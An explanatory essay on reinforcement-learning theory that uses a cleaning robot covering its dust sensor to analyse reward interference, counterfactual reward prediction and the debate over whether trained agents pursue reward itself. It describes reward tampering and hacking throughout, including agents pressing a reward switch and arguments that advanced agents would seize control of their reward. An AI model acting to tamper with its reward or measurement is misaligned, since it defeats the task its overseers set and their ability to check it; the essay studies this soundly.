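# What an agent needs in order to predict the reward of actions it did not take, and to optimise that reward

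## Reward-learning agents and the question about them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numbers that score the results of its actions. Nobody tells the program which action was right. It acts, receives a number, and changes its behaviour so that high numbers come more often. Programs have learned to play backgammon and Go this way, and developers also use reinforcement learning to train large language models that have already learned to predict text. The field calls the program the *agent*, the number the *reward*, and everything outside the agent the *environment*.

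Some arguments about artificial agents assume an agent that works out what reward each possible action would bring and then takes the action with the highest reward. This assumption may be modest or very demanding. A program of a few lines can do this for two buttons that it has pressed a hundred times each, but working out the reward for a button it has never pressed can be much harder.

### A robot with two actions

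An example is a cleaning robot that works in one room, round after round. Its designers want the room clean but cannot inspect it after every round, so they have installed a dust sensor. The robot receives a reward of 1 if the sensor registers no dust at the end of the round, and 0 otherwise. It can take one of two actions. Cleaning the room gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8. Covering the sensor with a cloth gives a reward of 1 with certainty, but the room stays dirty. After each round the cloth falls off and new dust settles, so every round starts the same way.

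The *state* is the condition of the environment at a given moment. In this room it includes the dust on the floor and whether a cloth lies over the sensor. Theorists usually make the Markov assumption, which is that the state contains everything from the past that helps to predict the next reward and state. A decision problem that satisfies this assumption is a *Markov decision process*. In the standard version the agent sees the state directly. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with the partially observable version, where the agent receives only an observation. A robot that cannot see the floor faces the partially observable version, because its reward depends on a sensor reading that may not match the dust.

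A *policy* is the rule, learned or fixed, that maps what the agent has observed to what it does, such as "always clean" or "clean nine times in ten, otherwise cover". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a policy over the whole history of observations and actions, because past events help the agent to identify how an unfamiliar environment works.

The *horizon* is the number of steps over which reward counts. With a horizon of T steps, the usual objective is the expected sum of T rewards. Many formulations use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, and multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so that distant rewards count for less. A *myopic* agent considers only the immediate result of its next action.

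Reward scores a single step, and an action that scores well now may spoil what comes later. For this reason most methods work with the *action value*, an estimate of the total future reward that follows from an action. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines it for an action a, a state s and a policy π as the expected discounted reward for taking a once and following π from then on:

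q_π(s, a) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

Here r₀ is the reward that follows a, and the later rewards follow the actions that π selects. With ten rounds and no discounting (γ = 1), if the robot will clean in all later rounds, cleaning now has a value of 8 and covering now has a value of 1 + 9 × 0.8 = 8.2. If it will cover in all later rounds, cleaning now has a value of 9.8 and covering now has a value of 10. The value of covering is 0.2 higher in either case, because in this room no round affects the next.

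The horizon matters if we change the example slightly. Suppose the cloth is in a cupboard, fetching it takes a whole round without reward, and it stays over the sensor once it is there. Over T rounds, cleaning earns 0.8T on average and fetching the cloth earns T − 1. The two are equal at five rounds, and fetching the cloth earns more over any longer horizon. A myopic robot compares only the rewards for the current round, 0.8 for cleaning and 0 for fetching, so it cleans however accurate its predictions are.

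An *optimal policy* is one for which no other policy has a higher value. In the original room, the optimal policy is to cover the sensor every time. This follows from the room, the sensor and the reward, whatever machine is in the room, but whether a particular robot ever arrives at that policy depends on the robot.

The designers wanted something else. Covering the sensor is a case of *reward interference*, in which the robot acts on the process that produces its reward instead of on the task the reward was meant to measure. Whether a single number can express what designers want is a larger question. The field's working assumption, known as the reward hypothesis, is that all goals amount to maximising the expected sum of such a number. Abel and colleagues cite a proof that this holds only for preferences that satisfy five conditions, one of which is that any two outcomes can be compared.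 In the cleaning robot's case, a number can easily express the preference for clean rooms, but the sensor measures cleanliness badly.

### Learning with and without a model

The robot has to learn the figures 0.8 and 1, and the obvious way is by trial. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the cycle that most reinforcement-learning algorithms share, in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, and then observes the next state and the reward. Repeating the cycle gives estimates only for the actions the agent takes, so learners need *exploration*, which means taking actions that do not look best so far. A common method is to pick an action at random in a small share of rounds.

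Zhu points out that trials in the physical world take time and money, that an exploratory action may break things or violate a safety rule, and that there is often no way to restore the starting conditions and try again. An agent that could predict the result of an action without taking it would avoid these problems.

An *untaken* action is one that the agent could have chosen on an occasion but did not, though it may well have taken that action on other occasions. An *untried* action is one that the agent has never taken in the relevant situation. If the robot covers on Monday and cleans on Tuesday, covering is untaken on Tuesday but not untried.

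Textbooks divide learners into two families. A *model-free* learner stores action values or a policy and has no separate model of what its actions cause. If the cleaning robot is model-free, all it knows about covering its sensor might be one number in a table, the average reward after past coverings. A *model-based* learner predicts the consequences of actions and uses those predictions to choose between them. *A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* describes the central part of its model as an estimate of the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action. Such an estimate is a *world model*. To compare actions by reward, the learner also needs a way to tell what reward each predicted state will bring. For the cleaning robot, the two parts might be "a cloth over the sensor stops it from registering dust" and "no dust registered, reward 1".

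Researchers use these terms more loosely than the definitions suggest. Zhu notes that they use "world model" for learned simulators, video generators and joint predictors of observations and actions, among other things, and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model. Abel and colleagues write that the field struggles to define "model-based" and "model-free" precisely, although they credit a few authors with exact definitions. They trace the difficulty to a habit of modelling environments rather than agents. The field has an agreed mathematical description of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no agreed description of an agent.

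Mixed cases are easy to find. A noughts-and-crosses program may have a model of which board each of its own moves produces, and look up a learned value for that board, but have no model of how its opponent will reply. Asking what a learner can predict is therefore usually more informative than asking which family it belongs to.

### Three robots in the same room

Put three robots in the room, one after another, with the same sensor and the same reward.

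One agent keeps a table of the average reward for each action. It starts out cleaning, and in one round out of ten it flips a coin between the two actions. It covers the sensor by chance in about one round in twenty, so the probability that it has not done so after 100 rounds is 0.95 to the power 100, or about 0.6 per cent. The first time it covers the sensor, it receives 1, which is more than its average of about 0.8 for cleaning, so from then on it covers the sensor in nearly every round. It has no information about why covering the sensor produces more reward. If a cloth over the sensor rang a bell in the next building and someone there pressed a reward button, the table would be the same.

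Another robot has never covered the sensor, but its model includes the sensor and the effect of cloth on sensors. It uses the model to predict a reward of 1 for covering the sensor, which is more than the 0.8 for cleaning, so it covers the sensor in the first round that it compares them.

The last robot does not explore and has no model that includes the sensor. Its arm could lift a cloth, but its software never evaluates that movement. It cleans for as long as it runs and collects a reward of 0.8 per round. A robot whose model ties reward to the dust on the floor would also keep cleaning, because it wrongly predicts a reward of 0 for covering the sensor. Its record of past cleanings cannot reveal this mistake if the sensor's readings have always matched the dust on the floor.

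Both robots cover the sensor and would keep doing so, so an observer who arrived late would have trouble telling the robot with the table from the one with the model. They differ in how they first come to cover it. The table robot has to do it by accident first, and designers who run long enough trials with a cloth in reach will probably see that happen. The robot with the model doesn't need the accident, so it may cover a sensor for the first time long after the trials are over, when somebody leaves a cloth nearby.

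### The question in three parts

The question "Can the agent predict what reward its other actions would bring, and optimise it?" combines three questions, and the answers differ between the robots.

An agent needs very little to predict the reward of an action it did not take if it has taken that action on other occasions and the occasions are alike. In every round in which the table robot covers, it still has a usable prediction of the reward for cleaning. It would need more if rounds differed, or if it had to predict what cleaning would have brought in that particular round, given everything that did happen.

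To choose by its prediction of reward, an agent needs a link from that prediction to its choice of action. A robot can predict reward correctly without having this link. In behaviour cloning, for example, a program learns to reproduce the actions in human demonstrations. Zhu explains that this training optimises agreement with the demonstrated actions, not cumulative reward. A robot trained this way on human cleaners will clean. If we add a module that correctly predicts a reward of 1 for covering, but connect it only to a display, the robot will still clean. The table robot has the simplest form of the link, since it takes the action with the higher predicted reward.

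An agent can't use a table of average rewards to predict the reward of an action it has never tried, because the table has either no entry for that action or only the arbitrary number the programmer put there at the start. The agent has to use knowledge of something else, such as how cloth behaves in general or the results of similar actions. This also has to be the right knowledge, since a perfect model of dust doesn't help a robot that has no representation of the sensor.

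The answers can differ for the same agent. The table robot predicts and chooses without foresight, while the cloned robot with the display has foresight of a sort but does not use it to choose. An argument that needs all three capacities therefore rests on a stronger assumption than an argument that needs only one or two.

### Why "sufficiently advanced" matters

Many of the best-known arguments about reward interference set a condition that the agent must meet, and the condition varies. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) attributes possible reward tampering to "sufficiently broadly acting agents", and gives the example of a board-game program that tampers with the sensor that counts its score. This condition concerns the range of actions open to the agent, and the table robot meets it, in its one room, as soon as a cloth is within reach. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*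 (2025) requires "a good model of the world and sufficient reasoning abilities", which let an agent apply what it knows about past rewards to new circumstances. The table robot lacks the foresight to meet this condition.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, draw their conclusion about agents with "sufficiently advanced" capabilities. They accept that most reported cases of reward hacking, the bad results of optimising a wrongly specified objective, have been harmless. Their claim is about how bad the outcome is, so a minor failure, such as a robot leaving a room dusty, has little bearing on it. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, also write about advanced agents, and conclude that these agents have an incentive to take control of their own reward.

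Readers dispute whether the premises of these arguments need the qualifier. Some think it asks for too much, since trial and error with a two-entry table is enough to produce a covered sensor. Others object from the opposite side that even a very advanced agent may not be trying to maximise reward. Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, replies to them. It also supports the qualifier by remarking that an agent with no understanding of how its actions could change its reward function will not try to change it. That seems right about trying, but the table robot still covers its sensor with the cloth, even though it has no notion of a sensor and does not try to deceive one.

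## What it means to predict the reward of an action not taken

Suppose the cleaning robot covers its sensor on a Tuesday, and somebody asks what reward cleaning would bring. The question could be about the total reward over all later rounds, the reward of a single round, or the reward cleaning would have brought on that Tuesday, with that day's dust on the floor. Researchers call all of these "counterfactual". *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) first applies the word to everything a reinforcement learner estimates, and later reserves it for what would have happened given that something else did happen. At least five meanings are worth separating, because a system has to store much more for some than for others.

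### Five meanings

The action value q_π(s, a) covers the reward expected in this round and all later ones. A learner can keep these values in a table with one number for each pair of state and action, so a robot with ten states and two actions needs 20 numbers. Simple learning rules can estimate them from experience. The table doesn't record how the reward comes about. An entry of 8 could stand for ten rounds that each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.8, or for eight rounds that are certain to give a reward of 1 followed by two that are certain to give none. If the designers change the rewards the sensor gives, the old numbers may be wrong, and the robot has to learn new ones by acting.

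A one-step reward prediction covers the current round only:

r(s, a) = E[ R | s, do(a) ]

R is the reward of the round, and do(a), a notation from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, means that somebody sets the action to a rather than just observing that a occurred. This prediction also takes 20 numbers, and it is all an agent needs in a *bandit*, a decision problem named after slot machines in which the agent repeatedly picks one of several "arms" and no choice affects later rounds. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) writes the reward distribution of a bandit arm x as P(Y | do(x)), where Y is the reward. When actions have later effects, the one-step prediction and the action value can differ. For instance, fetching the cloth from the cupboard has a one-step prediction of 0 but a high action value over a long horizon.

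An agent with a world model P(s′ | s, do(a)) and a reward model r(s, a) can calculate action values instead of looking them up. Here is the calculation, with s′ for the next state and a′ for the action taken there:

q_π(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′ | s, do(a)) Σ_a′ π(a′ | s′) q_π(s′, a′)

This is the *Bellman equation*, which defines the value of an action as the reward of this round plus the discounted average value of the next state. For the robot with ten states, the world model needs 200 probabilities, ten for each pair of state and action, and the reward model needs 20 numbers. The robot can then calculate the value of fetching the cloth before it has opened the cupboard, provided its probabilities for that step are right. If the designers change the reward, the robot replaces the 20 numbers in the reward model and recalculates.

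A causal model of the reward goes inside the round and describes how the reward comes about. For the original room, let u be 1 in the 20 per cent of rounds in which the dust resists cleaning, and 0 otherwise. Four equations describe the rest:

- dust = u if the robot cleans, 1 if it covers the sensor
- cloth = 0 if the robot cleans, 1 if it covers the sensor
- reading = dust × (1 − cloth)
- reward = 1 − reading

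With this model the robot can calculate E[ R | do(cloth = 1) ] = 1. The prediction holds whether the robot puts the cloth over the sensor or a visitor hangs a coat there. A world model need not contain the causal information this prediction requires. Nayebi (2026) points out in *What Capable Agents Must Know* that the probabilities of moving from one state to the next do not in general determine which parts of a single state cause which others, such as whether dust on the floor causes a simultaneous sensor reading. To make such predictions, the robot has to store the causes of each variable and the probability of each value given those causes.

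A strict counterfactual is about one occasion and takes into account what happened on it:

E[ R_b | s, a, r ]

When an agent has taken action a in state s and received reward r, R_b is the reward that action b would have brought on the same occasion. To calculate it, the agent works out which values of the hidden factors fit what happened, replaces a with b in the equations, and recalculates the reward with the hidden factors unchanged. If the robot cleaned and received 0, then u was 1, and covering would have brought 1. If it covered and received 1, it has learned nothing about u, because covering brings 1 whatever the dust is like, so its best prediction for cleaning is still 0.8.

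The calculation gets harder with two similar actions. Suppose the robot has a second brush, which also works in eight rounds out of ten, and it uses the first brush and receives 0. The second brush would have failed too if both brushes fail on the same greasy dust, but it would have worked if each fails on a different kind. Given only the success rates, the probability that the second brush would have worked could be anything from 0 to 1. To narrow this down, the robot has to know how the same hidden factor, here the kind of dust, affects the result of each action, which none of the other four predictions requires.

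### Pearl's three levels

Pearl (2018) describes a three-level hierarchy that limits which causal conclusions can be drawn from which information. The *associational* level is about what one observation indicates about another, written P(y | x). The *interventional* level is about what happens if somebody acts, written P(y | do(x)). The *counterfactual* level is about what would have happened under x, given that x′ and y′ happened, written P(y_x | x′, y′).

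The levels can give very different figures for the same situation. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary disease to which a quarter of patients are naturally resistant. A drug for it saves resistant patients and kills the others. Doctors mostly prescribe it to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients show. In the hospital's records, 74 per cent of patients who took the drug survived, against 32 per cent of those who did not. But if everyone took the drug, 25 per cent would survive, and if nobody took it, 40 per cent would. At the counterfactual level, only about 2 per cent of the patients who went without the drug and died would have lived if they had taken it. No experiment can sample from that group, since nobody can revive these patients and treat them differently.

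Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues place reinforcement learning at the interventional level. Action values, one-step reward predictions, world models and causal models of reward all belong there, because each describes what happens if the agent acts. A program that learned only from the hospital's records would fall short of that level and recommend the drug to everyone. An agent that chooses its own actions based on what it can observe avoids this error, because no hidden factor makes it more likely to give the drug to patients who would survive anyway.

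Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues prove the *causal hierarchy theorem*, which concerns whether information at one level is enough to answer questions at a higher one. They describe the world by a *structural causal model*, which consists of observable variables, hidden background variables with a probability distribution, and a function that determines each observable variable from its causes. The equations for the cleaning robot are a small example. A higher level *collapses* into a lower one if any two models that agree on everything at the lower level must also agree on everything at the higher level. According to the theorem, the probability of drawing a model with a collapse at random from all those with the same observable variables is zero. The theorem assumes a finite number of variables with finitely many values, and no causal loops.

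For the step from interventions to counterfactuals, the proof takes two settings of a model's hidden factors that lead to different outcomes under some action, and swaps those outcomes in a small share of cases. This changes the answers to some counterfactual questions but leaves the probabilities that follow each intervention the same. Someone who knows only the interventional probabilities therefore cannot tell the two models apart, even with more data of the same kind or a faster computer.

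The theorem shows that some counterfactual questions stay open, but others may still have a partial or definite answer. For instance, when the first brush has just worked, the success rates narrow down the answer for the second. Each brush fails in 20 per cent of rounds, so both work in at least 60 per cent of rounds and at most 80 per cent. Given that the first brush worked, the probability that the second would have worked is therefore between 0.75 and 1.

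### Two machines with the same record

The gap can be complete even in a simpler example. Machines A and B each have two buttons, a and b, and each machine tosses a hidden fair coin before every round. U is 1 if the coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. On machine A, both buttons give a reward of U. On machine B, button a gives U and button b gives 1 − U.

| Hidden coin | Machine A: a pays | Machine A: b pays | Machine B: a pays | Machine B: b pays |
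|---|---|---|---|---|
| U = 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| U = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

An agent presses button a and receives a reward of 0, so the coin must have landed on tails. Button b would also have given 0 on machine A, but it would have given 1 on machine B. Anyone who knows which machine it is can be certain what b would have given.

The agent cannot find out which machine it has by playing. Each toss is independent of earlier rounds. Button a pays 1 with probability 1/2 on both machines. Button b pays 1 on machine A when the coin is heads and on machine B when it is tails, so it also pays 1 with probability 1/2 on both. Any sequence of n payments therefore has probability (1/2)ⁿ on either machine. This holds however the agent chooses buttons, because its choices can depend only on the record so far, which is equally likely on either machine. An observer who starts with even odds between the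 machines still has even odds after any number of rounds.

The proof relies on the agent pressing only one button per toss. If it could press both on the same toss, one round would be enough, because equal payments mean machine A and unequal payments mean machine B. In some real decisions, the agent can see the reward of the action it did not take. For example, an investor who buys one share can look up how the other performed. The cleaning robot cannot do this, because once it covers the sensor, cleaning is not tested in that round.

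Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues give a medical version of the same construction. A trial finds that a treatment makes no difference to the survival rate. One patient took it and died. In one model that fits all the trial data, this patient would have died anyway, and in another the patient would certainly have lived without the treatment.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* applies this point to capable agents in Corollary 2. Nayebi's other theorems concern what an agent must have learned if it does well at certain prediction tasks, and they include conditions under which one can recover an approximate world model from its behaviour. The corollary shows that even if the recovered model gives exactly the right probability of every next state after every action, which is enough to plan perfectly, it does not in general determine what would have happened under a different action on the same occasion.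 The proof uses the two machines, with next states in place of payments. In one model the next state equals U whatever the agent does, and in the other it equals U after one action and 1 − U after the other. To choose between them, one would need a model of the hidden noise and of what Nayebi calls its "cross-action coupling", meaning how the same noise affects the outcome of each action.

Nayebi makes an exception for deterministic environments, in which the state and the action completely determine the next state, s′ = f(s, a). An agent that knows the interventional probabilities in such an environment, which are all 0 or 1, knows f. It can then work out what another action would have led to by applying f to that action and the same state, because there is no noise whose effect it would have to guess. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) also uses deterministic models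 as its simple example of a collapse in the hierarchy.

Random draws from all possible models would never produce such an environment, but people often build them. The rules of chess are deterministic, and so is a simulator that takes its random numbers from a saved starting value, as long as that value counts as part of the state. The two machines are also deterministic for anyone who can see the coin. Whether the exception applies to an agent therefore depends on both what the agent can observe and how its environment works.

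### When the strict kind earns more reward

Knowing the answer would not raise the agent's average reward on either machine. The agent has to press a button before it knows anything about the coin, so every way of playing earns 0.5 per round on average.

An agent usually chooses before the reward arrives, so the best it can do is take the action with the highest expected reward given what it knows then. Estimating that expected reward is an interventional prediction. Working out what reward another button would have given in a finished round can help only if something hidden carries over to the next one. Suppose the machine kept the same coin for two rounds. After a zero from button a, the agent needs to predict whether b will give a reward next. It can still press b in the next round, and it can learn the answer by pressing a and then b a few times.

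Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015), in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders*, found a case in which an ordinary bandit learner does miss something. An *unobserved confounder* is a hidden factor that affects both the choice of action and the reward. In their example, a casino has two slot machines, M1 and M2. The casino knows that a gambler's natural choice depends on whether the gambler is drunk and whether the machines are blinking, although gamblers don't know this about themselves. All four combinations are equally common. The casino programs the machines to detect the combination and pay badly on the machine the gambler is inclined to play.

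| Gambler | Lights | Inclined to play | Chance of a win if the gambler follows the inclination | Chance of a win if the gambler goes against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | Off | M1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Sober | Blinking | M2 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Drunk | Off | M2 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Drunk | Blinking | M1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Gamblers who choose freely between two machines win 15 per cent of the time. The law requires a win rate of 30 per cent, so government inspectors test the machines by assigning gamblers to them at random, and find a win rate of 30 per cent on each. A standard bandit learner also estimates 30 per cent for each machine, so it cannot distinguish between them by win rate. But a gambler who always chose the machine they were not inclined to play would win 45 per cent of the time.

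The standard learner looks for the action a with the highest E[ Y | do(a) ]. Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl propose the *regret decision criterion*, under which the learner looks for the action with the highest E[ Y_a | X = x ], where x is the action it was about to take. To learn these averages, the agent stops just before it acts, records its inclination, and then selects an action, which may be a different one. The inclination is a clue to the hidden factors.

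They tested the idea by simulating 1,000 rounds of play 1,000 times. All the players used Thompson sampling, which keeps a range of plausible win rates for each option, draws one value from each range and plays the option with the highest draw. Regret was the reward lost compared with a player who can see the hidden factors. Ordinary Thompson sampling, which ignores the inclination, had an average regret of 150.47, which is what random play would lose. Using the inclination as extra information reduced this to 11.03. A further version also started with the casino floor's records of how gamblers fare when they follow their inclination, and gave extra weight to whichever machine looked better. Its average regret was 0.94, although single repetitions varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 15.

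A second simulated casino was built to mislead in a different way.

There, M1 had the higher win rate among gamblers who played freely (40 per cent against 15), while M2 did slightly better when inspectors assigned gamblers at random (37.5 per cent against 35). The average regrets were 83.56 for the player that ignored its inclination, 13.39 for the one that used it, and 4.71 for the one that also had the records. In both casinos, most of the improvement came from taking the inclination into account. The third player combined two changes, so the simulations don't show how much the records contributed.

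*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a learner that keeps one estimate for each pair of intention and action. In the casino that makes four estimates, where an ordinary bandit learner keeps two. Two extra entries and some way to register what it was about to do would be enough for the table robot to predict the reward of an action it did not take.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee reply to the objection that this looks like an ordinary bandit problem with one more observation. An ordinary observation, such as the weather, is the same whether or not the agent interferes with its own choice. An inclination is the action that would have occurred without interference, and the action the agent finally selects replaces it. This is why the quantity formally belongs to the counterfactual level. They are right about the definition, but the learner never has to answer a question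 like the one about the two machines. It conditions on its inclination, not on a reward it has already received, so it can learn every average it needs by trial.

With only two actions, the agent can calculate the missing averages from observation and ordinary experiments. Gamblers randomly assigned to M1 win with probability 0.30. Half of them were already inclined to play M1, and they win with probability 0.15, so the other half must win with probability 0.45. With three or more actions, observation and ordinary experiments don't generally determine these averages, so the agent has to record its inclinations and experiment.

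Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee extend the method to Markov decision processes. They prove that the best policy that uses the intended action earns at least as much as the best policy that ignores it, because an agent can always disregard its intention. They also construct a bandit, with rewards between 0 and 1, in which any learner that ignores its intention earns on average at least 0.5 less per round than the best learner that uses it. Without unobserved confounders, using the intention gives no advantage, because it carries no information about the reward beyond what the state already provides.

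The method also needs someone free to act against the inclination. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) argues that in medicine it is often impossible or unethical to overrule a patient's or doctor's decision. It proposes learning instead from records of who followed the recommended treatment, which reveal some of the same hidden differences between patients.

Gamblers and doctors have inclinations with hidden causes. A program whose choices depend only on its recorded observations and fresh random numbers has no such inclinations, so the regret decision criterion would not improve its choices. The cleaning robot could acquire one if, for example, heat in its circuits affected both its choices and its sensor. Otherwise, to decide whether to cover the sensor in the next round, it needs an interventional prediction of the reward but not a strict counterfactual.

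## Getting reward and choosing actions for the sake of reward

A robot that correctly predicts the reward for covering its sensor may or may not act on the prediction. People who say that a system "optimises reward" can mean any of four things:

- The system receives a lot of reward.
- Past rewards shaped its behaviour.
- It chooses actions by comparing the rewards it predicts for them.
- It would rather have the reward with the task undone than the task done without reward.

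Alex Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, uses the last of these to define a *reward optimiser*, an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably prefers "reward but no task completion" to "task completion but no reward". His example is a person who would choose the reward of eating pizza over the pizza. The definition is only about choices, so a reward optimiser need not represent reward or search for it.

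The cleaning robot doesn't quite face this choice in its room, because cleaning usually earns a reward too. Suppose the designers change the sensor so that cleaning leaves the room clean but earns no reward, while covering still leaves it dirty and earns a reward of 1. They give each of five robots time to learn about the change. The table shows the robots and their average rewards in the original room.

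| Robot | Average reward | Did reward shape it? | Does it compare predicted rewards? | Does it give up a clean room for reward? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers programmed it to cover | 1 | No | No | Yes, with a cloth |
| Imitates human cleaners | About 0.8 | No | No | No |
| Keeps a table of average rewards | 0.99 | Yes | Yes | Yes, once it has tried the cloth |
| Has a model that ties reward to dust | 0.8 | Only if it learned the model from rewards | Yes | Not until it corrects the model |
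| Has a model that includes the sensor | 1 | Only if it learned the model from rewards | Yes | Yes |

The robot programmed to cover gets the maximum reward without learning or predicting anything. It also makes the choice that defines a reward optimiser, at least in this room. The word "reliably" in the definition has to exclude this robot, and we can check this by changing the means of getting reward. If the designers replace the cloth with a switch that sets the reward to 1, this robot still reaches for a cloth. The robot with the sensor model presses the switch if its model includes the switch, and the robot with the table does so after pressing it once by accident.

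Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly distinguishes AI models that seek reward from models with a rote habit that happens to bring reward, such as writing the expected answer into a program when the test is faulty.

### How reward changes a policy that does not represent it

Turner's argument is mainly about *policy-gradient* methods, which adjust the parameters θ of a policy π_θ in the direction of higher expected reward. The parameters might be the weights of a neural network. Let τ be a complete run of states and actions, P_θ(τ) its probability under the policy, and R(τ) its total reward. The expected reward is

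J(θ) = Σ_τ P_θ(τ) R(τ)

The gradient of P_θ(τ) equals P_θ(τ) times the gradient of its logarithm. The gradient of J is therefore an average over the runs that the policy itself produces:

∇J(θ) = E[ R(τ) ∇ log P_θ(τ) ]

The probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factor, the policy's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for the next states. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the environment's terms drop out because they do not depend on θ. This leaves the formula that Turner gives in reply to a reader who thinks reinforcement learners optimise reward by definition:

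∇J(θ) = E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) R(τ) ]

Here ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the change in the parameters that would make action a_t more likely in state s_t. The learner acts, observes the total reward, and changes its parameters to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to that reward. It needs no model of the environment, because the environment's probabilities no longer appear in the formula.

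A cleaning robot can learn this way with a single parameter. Let it cover the sensor with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)), so that a higher θ makes covering more likely. With a step size of 1, each round has one of three effects:

- The robot covers and receives 1, so θ rises by 1 − p.
- It cleans and receives 1, so θ falls by p.
- It cleans and receives 0, so θ stays the same.

The average change is p(1 − p) − 0.8p(1 − p), or 0.2p(1 − p). It is positive whenever p is between 0 and 1, so on average the robot moves towards covering. The 0.2 is the difference in reward between the two actions, but the robot stores θ, not that difference or any other prediction of reward. Reward multiplies the update and plays no part in choosing the next action, so if the designers disconnected the reward after training, the robot would keep covering.

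The robot can only learn from actions it takes. The average change in p is 0.05 per round at p = 0.5 and about 250 times smaller at p = 0.001, and there is no change if p is exactly 0. Until the robot first covers, each successful cleaning also lowers p slightly. As a result, about 6 per cent of robots that start at p = 0.001 have still never covered after 10,000 rounds, compared with fewer than one in 20,000 if p had stayed at 0.001.

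### Turner's argument

In Turner's account, reward changes the agent so that certain actions become more likely in certain situations. He proposes calling it a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something the agent enjoys or wants. In an earlier version of his essay, he wrote that reward strengthens the computations that came before it. He corrected this in November 2022, because it is not true of policy-gradient methods in general.

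Turner then argues that what the agent comes to value depends on what it was computing when it acted. People who buy a pizza may be thinking that the shop is nearby and that it will be fun to see their friends. The reward makes such thoughts more likely to guide them next time. If they were thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, the reward would strengthen that thought too, and he accepts that this could lead to a reward optimiser. But he expects an agent that learns to put away rubbish to be computing things about rubbish. He sees no more reason to expect it to pursue reward than to expect it to pursue blue walls because it works in a room that has them.

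This premise is weaker for language models, which are trained on a great deal of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Turner left that case open in 2022. In 2025 he added that he had not understood how pretraining could give models thoughts about reward early on, and that training on human feedback may well reinforce those thoughts.

Another of Turner's premises is that training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. He uses it to answer the objection that training selects agents for high reward and should therefore produce agents that want reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training selects as strongly for reaching red objects as for reaching the goal. He also compares training to evolution, which selected for reproductive success and produced humans who mostly care about other things.

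The comparison with evolution shows that selecting for something need not produce an agent that pursues it, but the point about red objects holds only while reward and task coincide. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will tend to get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to do the task, so gradient descent should come to favour the first policy. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, answered that reward and task may coincide so closely in the early examples that the agent comes to want to do the task, and that it may then avoid exploring anything that would change what it wants.

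Lukas Finnveden added that Byrnes's answer is less plausible when there are always small gaps between the two. An AI that humans train by rating its answers can almost always do slightly better by working out which answer they will rate highest. For the cleaning robot, the size of the gap depends on whether there is a cloth in the room during training.

Turner also has to deal with the theorems that guarantee convergence to an optimal policy. He illustrates them with value iteration, an algorithm that repeatedly passes the value of each state back to the states that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, its value would eventually reach the agent's present state, and the agent would set out to get the drug. Turner replies that the guarantee doesn't apply to a real agent, which can't try everything because doing so would soon kill it. He is right about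 guarantees of that kind, but an agent can discover the cloth without trying everything, and the robot with the sensor model doesn't need to try the cloth at all.

The last premise concerns an agent clever enough to understand the reward button. Turner argues that by then it already cares about putting rubbish away. It can foresee that pressing the button would make it more inclined to press it again and less inclined to deal with rubbish, so it decides not to press. He therefore advises developers to keep the button away from an AI until it can model what the button does. For the robot with the sensor model, the equivalent advice would mean leaving a cloth in the room at the worst time.

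The advice makes sense only if the agent's choices no longer depend on predicted reward by that stage. Jacob Cannell objected that an agent able to foresee the effects of its own learning could also foresee the reward, and would pursue it unless something else weighed against it. Turner answered that long before people knew of any reward circuitry, they noticed that vices are habit-forming and could avoid them for that reason. People clearly do this sometimes, but they have aims other than reward to protect. Whether artificial agents would have such aims is the point in dispute.

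Turner's conclusion is more moderate than his title. He thinks intelligent agents will probably care about reward to some degree, but that it will not be their main motive. He does not rule out agents that care about it strongly, since some people do, but he denies that this is the default outcome.

### Cohen's video games

In *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Michael Cohen disagrees about capable agents. He argues that in some tasks an agent cannot do well unless it watches its reward in the short run to learn how to get more later. He responds to the objection while defending one of the six assumptions behind his paper on agents that intervene in their own reward.

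His example is an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. On the first play of each game, it doesn't know what earns points. To do well, it has to consider different ideas about where reward comes from, test them, and act on the ones that the tests support.

In a very simple set of such games, each game has ten buttons. One button pays 1 every time and the others pay nothing, and the paying button differs from game to game. Over 50 plays, a player who ignores the payments and presses at random earns an average of 5, while a player who tries the buttons in turn and stays with the one that pays earns an average of 45.5. No fixed habit of pressing particular buttons can come close to this across many games.

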